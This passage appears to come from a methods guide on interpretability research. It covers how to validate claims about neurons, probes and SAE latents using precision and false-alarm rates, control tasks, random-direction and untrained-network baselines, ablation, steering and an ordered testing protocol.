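The label looks almost perfect on the strongest examples, but fewer than a third of all active tokens are French. Reading 50 tokens per band would give an estimate of the overall French share with a standard error of about five percentage points, mostly from uncertainty about the weak band.

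Whether weak activations matter depends on how the researcher uses the latent. If any activation above zero counts as a detection, all 1,000 tokens count equally and precision is 31%. If the researcher is interested in the latent's total contribution to the reconstruction, each token should count in proportion to its activation. About 58% of the total activation is then on French tokens, assuming that the French tokens in each band have the band's average activation. Reporting each band separately lets readers choose a threshold that suits their purpose.

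A latent's precision is the share of texts activating it that contain the concept. Its *specificity*, in the medical sense, is the share of texts without the concept that don't activate it, or one minus the false-alarm rate. A latent with 99.9% specificity can still have low precision if the concept is rare enough. To estimate specificity or the hit rate, the researcher also has to label tokens on which the latent is inactive.

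### Control tasks for probes

A trained probe can also score well for the wrong reason. It might learn to identify parts of speech by remembering that "walk" is usually a verb, without using any grammatical information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a *control task* to measure how easily a probe can memorise words:

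1. Give each distinct word a random label, with the same proportions of labels as in the real task.
2. Give every occurrence of a word the same label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the *probe selectivity*.

The labels have to be consistent because no probe could predict labels drawn separately for each occurrence. With consistent labels, a probe can do well on new sentences only by recognising words it saw in training.

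Hewitt and Liang tested probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real task are almost the same, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its success is poor evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. A linear probe's success is better evidence, although it can also memorise a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random labels. Dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting that randomly switches off part of a network during training, didn't reliably reduce memorisation by probes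 with hidden layers.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random parts of speech to words as a control task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

Critics question whether the control task is a fair comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the task almost trivial and unlike natural language. The best possible model memorises the labels of words it has seen and assigns the most common label to new ones.

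Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained language model with a random one, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. A layer could therefore give a probe high selectivity just because individual words are harder to recognise there.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes on ELMo's first layer had higher real-task accuracy than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that probes may be using word identity more easily in the first layer, so the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't establish that it contains more grammatical information.

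*Information gain* is an alternative to selectivity that tries to measure the information more directly. It estimates how much more information about the label the activations contain than a simplified version of them does. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that gain and selectivity have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a measure based on the probability the probe gives to the correct label, so they should then favour similar probes. But when the paper used accuracy for selectivity and cross-entropy for gain, the rank correlations between the two were only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. Comparing the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion gave correlations about as low, so the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy seems to matter more than the choice of criterion.

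*Minimum description length* measures the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a separate label for every word needs a long description. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this method doesn't need the tuning that Hewitt and Liang recommend to maximise selectivity.

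For labels on whole texts, the control should assign random labels to something that recurs across texts. If each text appears only once and has its own random label, any probe will perform at chance on new texts, and subtracting that score does not measure memorisation. For a probe that classifies statements about cities as true or false, a useful control would give each city one random label for every statement about it. If the probe learned those labels almost as well as the real ones, it might just be recognising cities.

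### Random directions and untrained networks

A control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. A researcher can also keep the labels and compare the chosen direction with random ones. Let Δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance within each class. Along a direction v of length 1, the classes are

(v·Δ) / √(vᵀΣv)

standard deviations apart. For a random v in d dimensions, (v·Δ)² averages |Δ|²/d and vᵀΣv averages tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. The typical separation is therefore about |Δ|/√tr(Σ).

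If the projections follow bell curves, a typical random direction has an AUC of about 0.53 when this ratio is 0.1 and about 0.76 when it is 1. In the second case, a direction that scored 0.76 would be no better than a typical random one, even though its score is well above the chance level of 0.5. The ratio can be this high when the classes differ in something that affects many dimensions at once, such as text length.

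Searching through many units can also turn up false matches by chance. Suppose a researcher has eight texts with a concept and eight without. A unit whose responses have nothing to do with the concept has a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all eight positive texts first. Among 65,536 such units, about five would separate the texts perfectly by luck. To estimate how high a score luck can produce, the researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search and record the best score. The researcher should also test the winning unit on new texts.

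A probe may succeed even if the network has learned nothing, because a network with random weights still produces activations that contain information about its input. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design shows how much training adds to the probe's performance.

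The same comparison exposed a problem with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector also produced similar maps, which suggests that the maps looked reasonable because they traced object edges.

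As a control, Dravid and colleagues ran their matching procedure on pairs of untrained networks. These pairs produced few Rosetta Neurons, and the number didn't rise steadily with network size, so having more neurons can't by itself explain the increase they found in larger trained networks.

### What ablation and steering add

Selectivity describes how a unit's response varies with the input, whereas ablation and steering test whether changing the response affects the output. A unit that responds only to buses has a selectivity index of 1, but removing it changes nothing if all its outgoing weights are zero. Conversely, removing a unit that gives the same response to every image could disrupt the next layer, which may depend on that constant input, even though the unit's index is 0.

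*Ablation* replaces a unit's response with a fixed value. Morcos and colleagues ablated single units in three image networks and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the third, trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. All three results were qualitatively similar when they replaced the selectivity index with the mutual information between a unit's activity and the class.

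The value at which a unit is fixed during ablation can change the result. Morcos and colleagues used zero, and were surprised to find that setting a unit to its average response did more damage. Ablation results are therefore easier to interpret if they cover more than one replacement value.

A small effect doesn't show that the network ignores the information either. Suppose that two units carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Removing one has no effect, but removing both destroys the signal. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raise this objection and add that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training loss to

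loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity index)

A negative α discourages selectivity in every unit before the output layer, and a positive α encourages it.

With α = −1, average selectivity in an 18-layer network fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy on new images rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy fell back to its original level. In a second network, average selectivity fell by a factor of about 20, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks tested. In the 18-layer network, accuracy fell to about 25% at the strongest setting.

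The networks might have kept the same selectivity in directions that combine several units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Training against selectivity also made these combinations less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Most of the network therefore lost selectivity in all directions, but a researcher who examined only single units near the output would underestimate how much selectivity remained there.

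This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective units, but it doesn't show that selective units are useless in networks that have learned to use them. Selectivity for classes is also different from selectivity for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. If removing a unit reduces accuracy on buses from 80% to 30% and doesn't affect the other 999 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing a selective unit could harm some classes and improve others, with little effect on overall accuracy, and that the harmed class wasn't always the one the unit preferred. A test of what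 a unit does should therefore report results for each class.

Steering adds activity along a direction, whereas ablation removes it. If adding a direction makes a model write in French, later layers can respond to that direction, but it may not be active every time the model normally writes French, and it may also be active at other times. Ablating a unit on inputs that contain the concept tests whether the network needs the unit for those inputs, and steering on inputs without the concept tests whether added activity is enough to produce the effect. Random directions provide a baseline for both.

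Dravid and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, on code that Pythia's JavaScript neuron had selected. GPT-2 learned JavaScript almost as well as it did from the correctly labelled set, with a perplexity of 3.02 compared with 3.01. This confirms that the neuron selects JavaScript accurately. Testing whether Pythia uses the neuron to write JavaScript would require an intervention in Pythia.

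### An ordered protocol

The following steps apply to a neuron, a probe or an SAE latent, with "this latent responds to French text" as the example.

1. **State what would refute the claim.** Leavitt and Morcos recommend specific hypotheses with results that would count against them. A researcher might predict a hit rate of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Choose the latent, the label and the threshold on one set of texts, and use different texts for everything that follows.

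2. **Sample all response levels.** Take texts from every band of activity, including zero. Have people or a model label them without seeing the activations. If a model does the labelling, check its labels against people's on borderline cases as well as easy ones.

3. **Write near-miss inputs.** Try Spanish and Italian text, English text about Paris, and English sentences with a few French words. To find missed cases, try French slang, legal French and French with spelling mistakes. Use norm-matched inputs where possible, and mix French with other content in case the latent is hyperselective.

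4. **Compare with controls.** Run the same tests on random directions, on the best latent from a search with shuffled labels, and on an untrained network with its own SAE. For a trained probe, add a control task.

5. **Report hits and false alarms at the true base rate.** Estimate how common French is in the texts where the latent will be used, then calculate precision from the two rates. Keep the near-misses separate, because their frequency is the researcher's choice. Rare concepts need many negative examples. If one text in 1,000 is French and the hit rate is 60%, precision exceeds 50% only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.06%. Even with no false alarms at all, it takes about 5,000 randomly chosen texts in other languages to be 95% confident of that.

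6. **Intervene.** Ablate the latent on French texts and steer with its decoder vector on other texts. Measure the effect on French and on unrelated outputs, and compare it with interventions of the same size along random directions. If ablation has no effect, remove related latents together before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.
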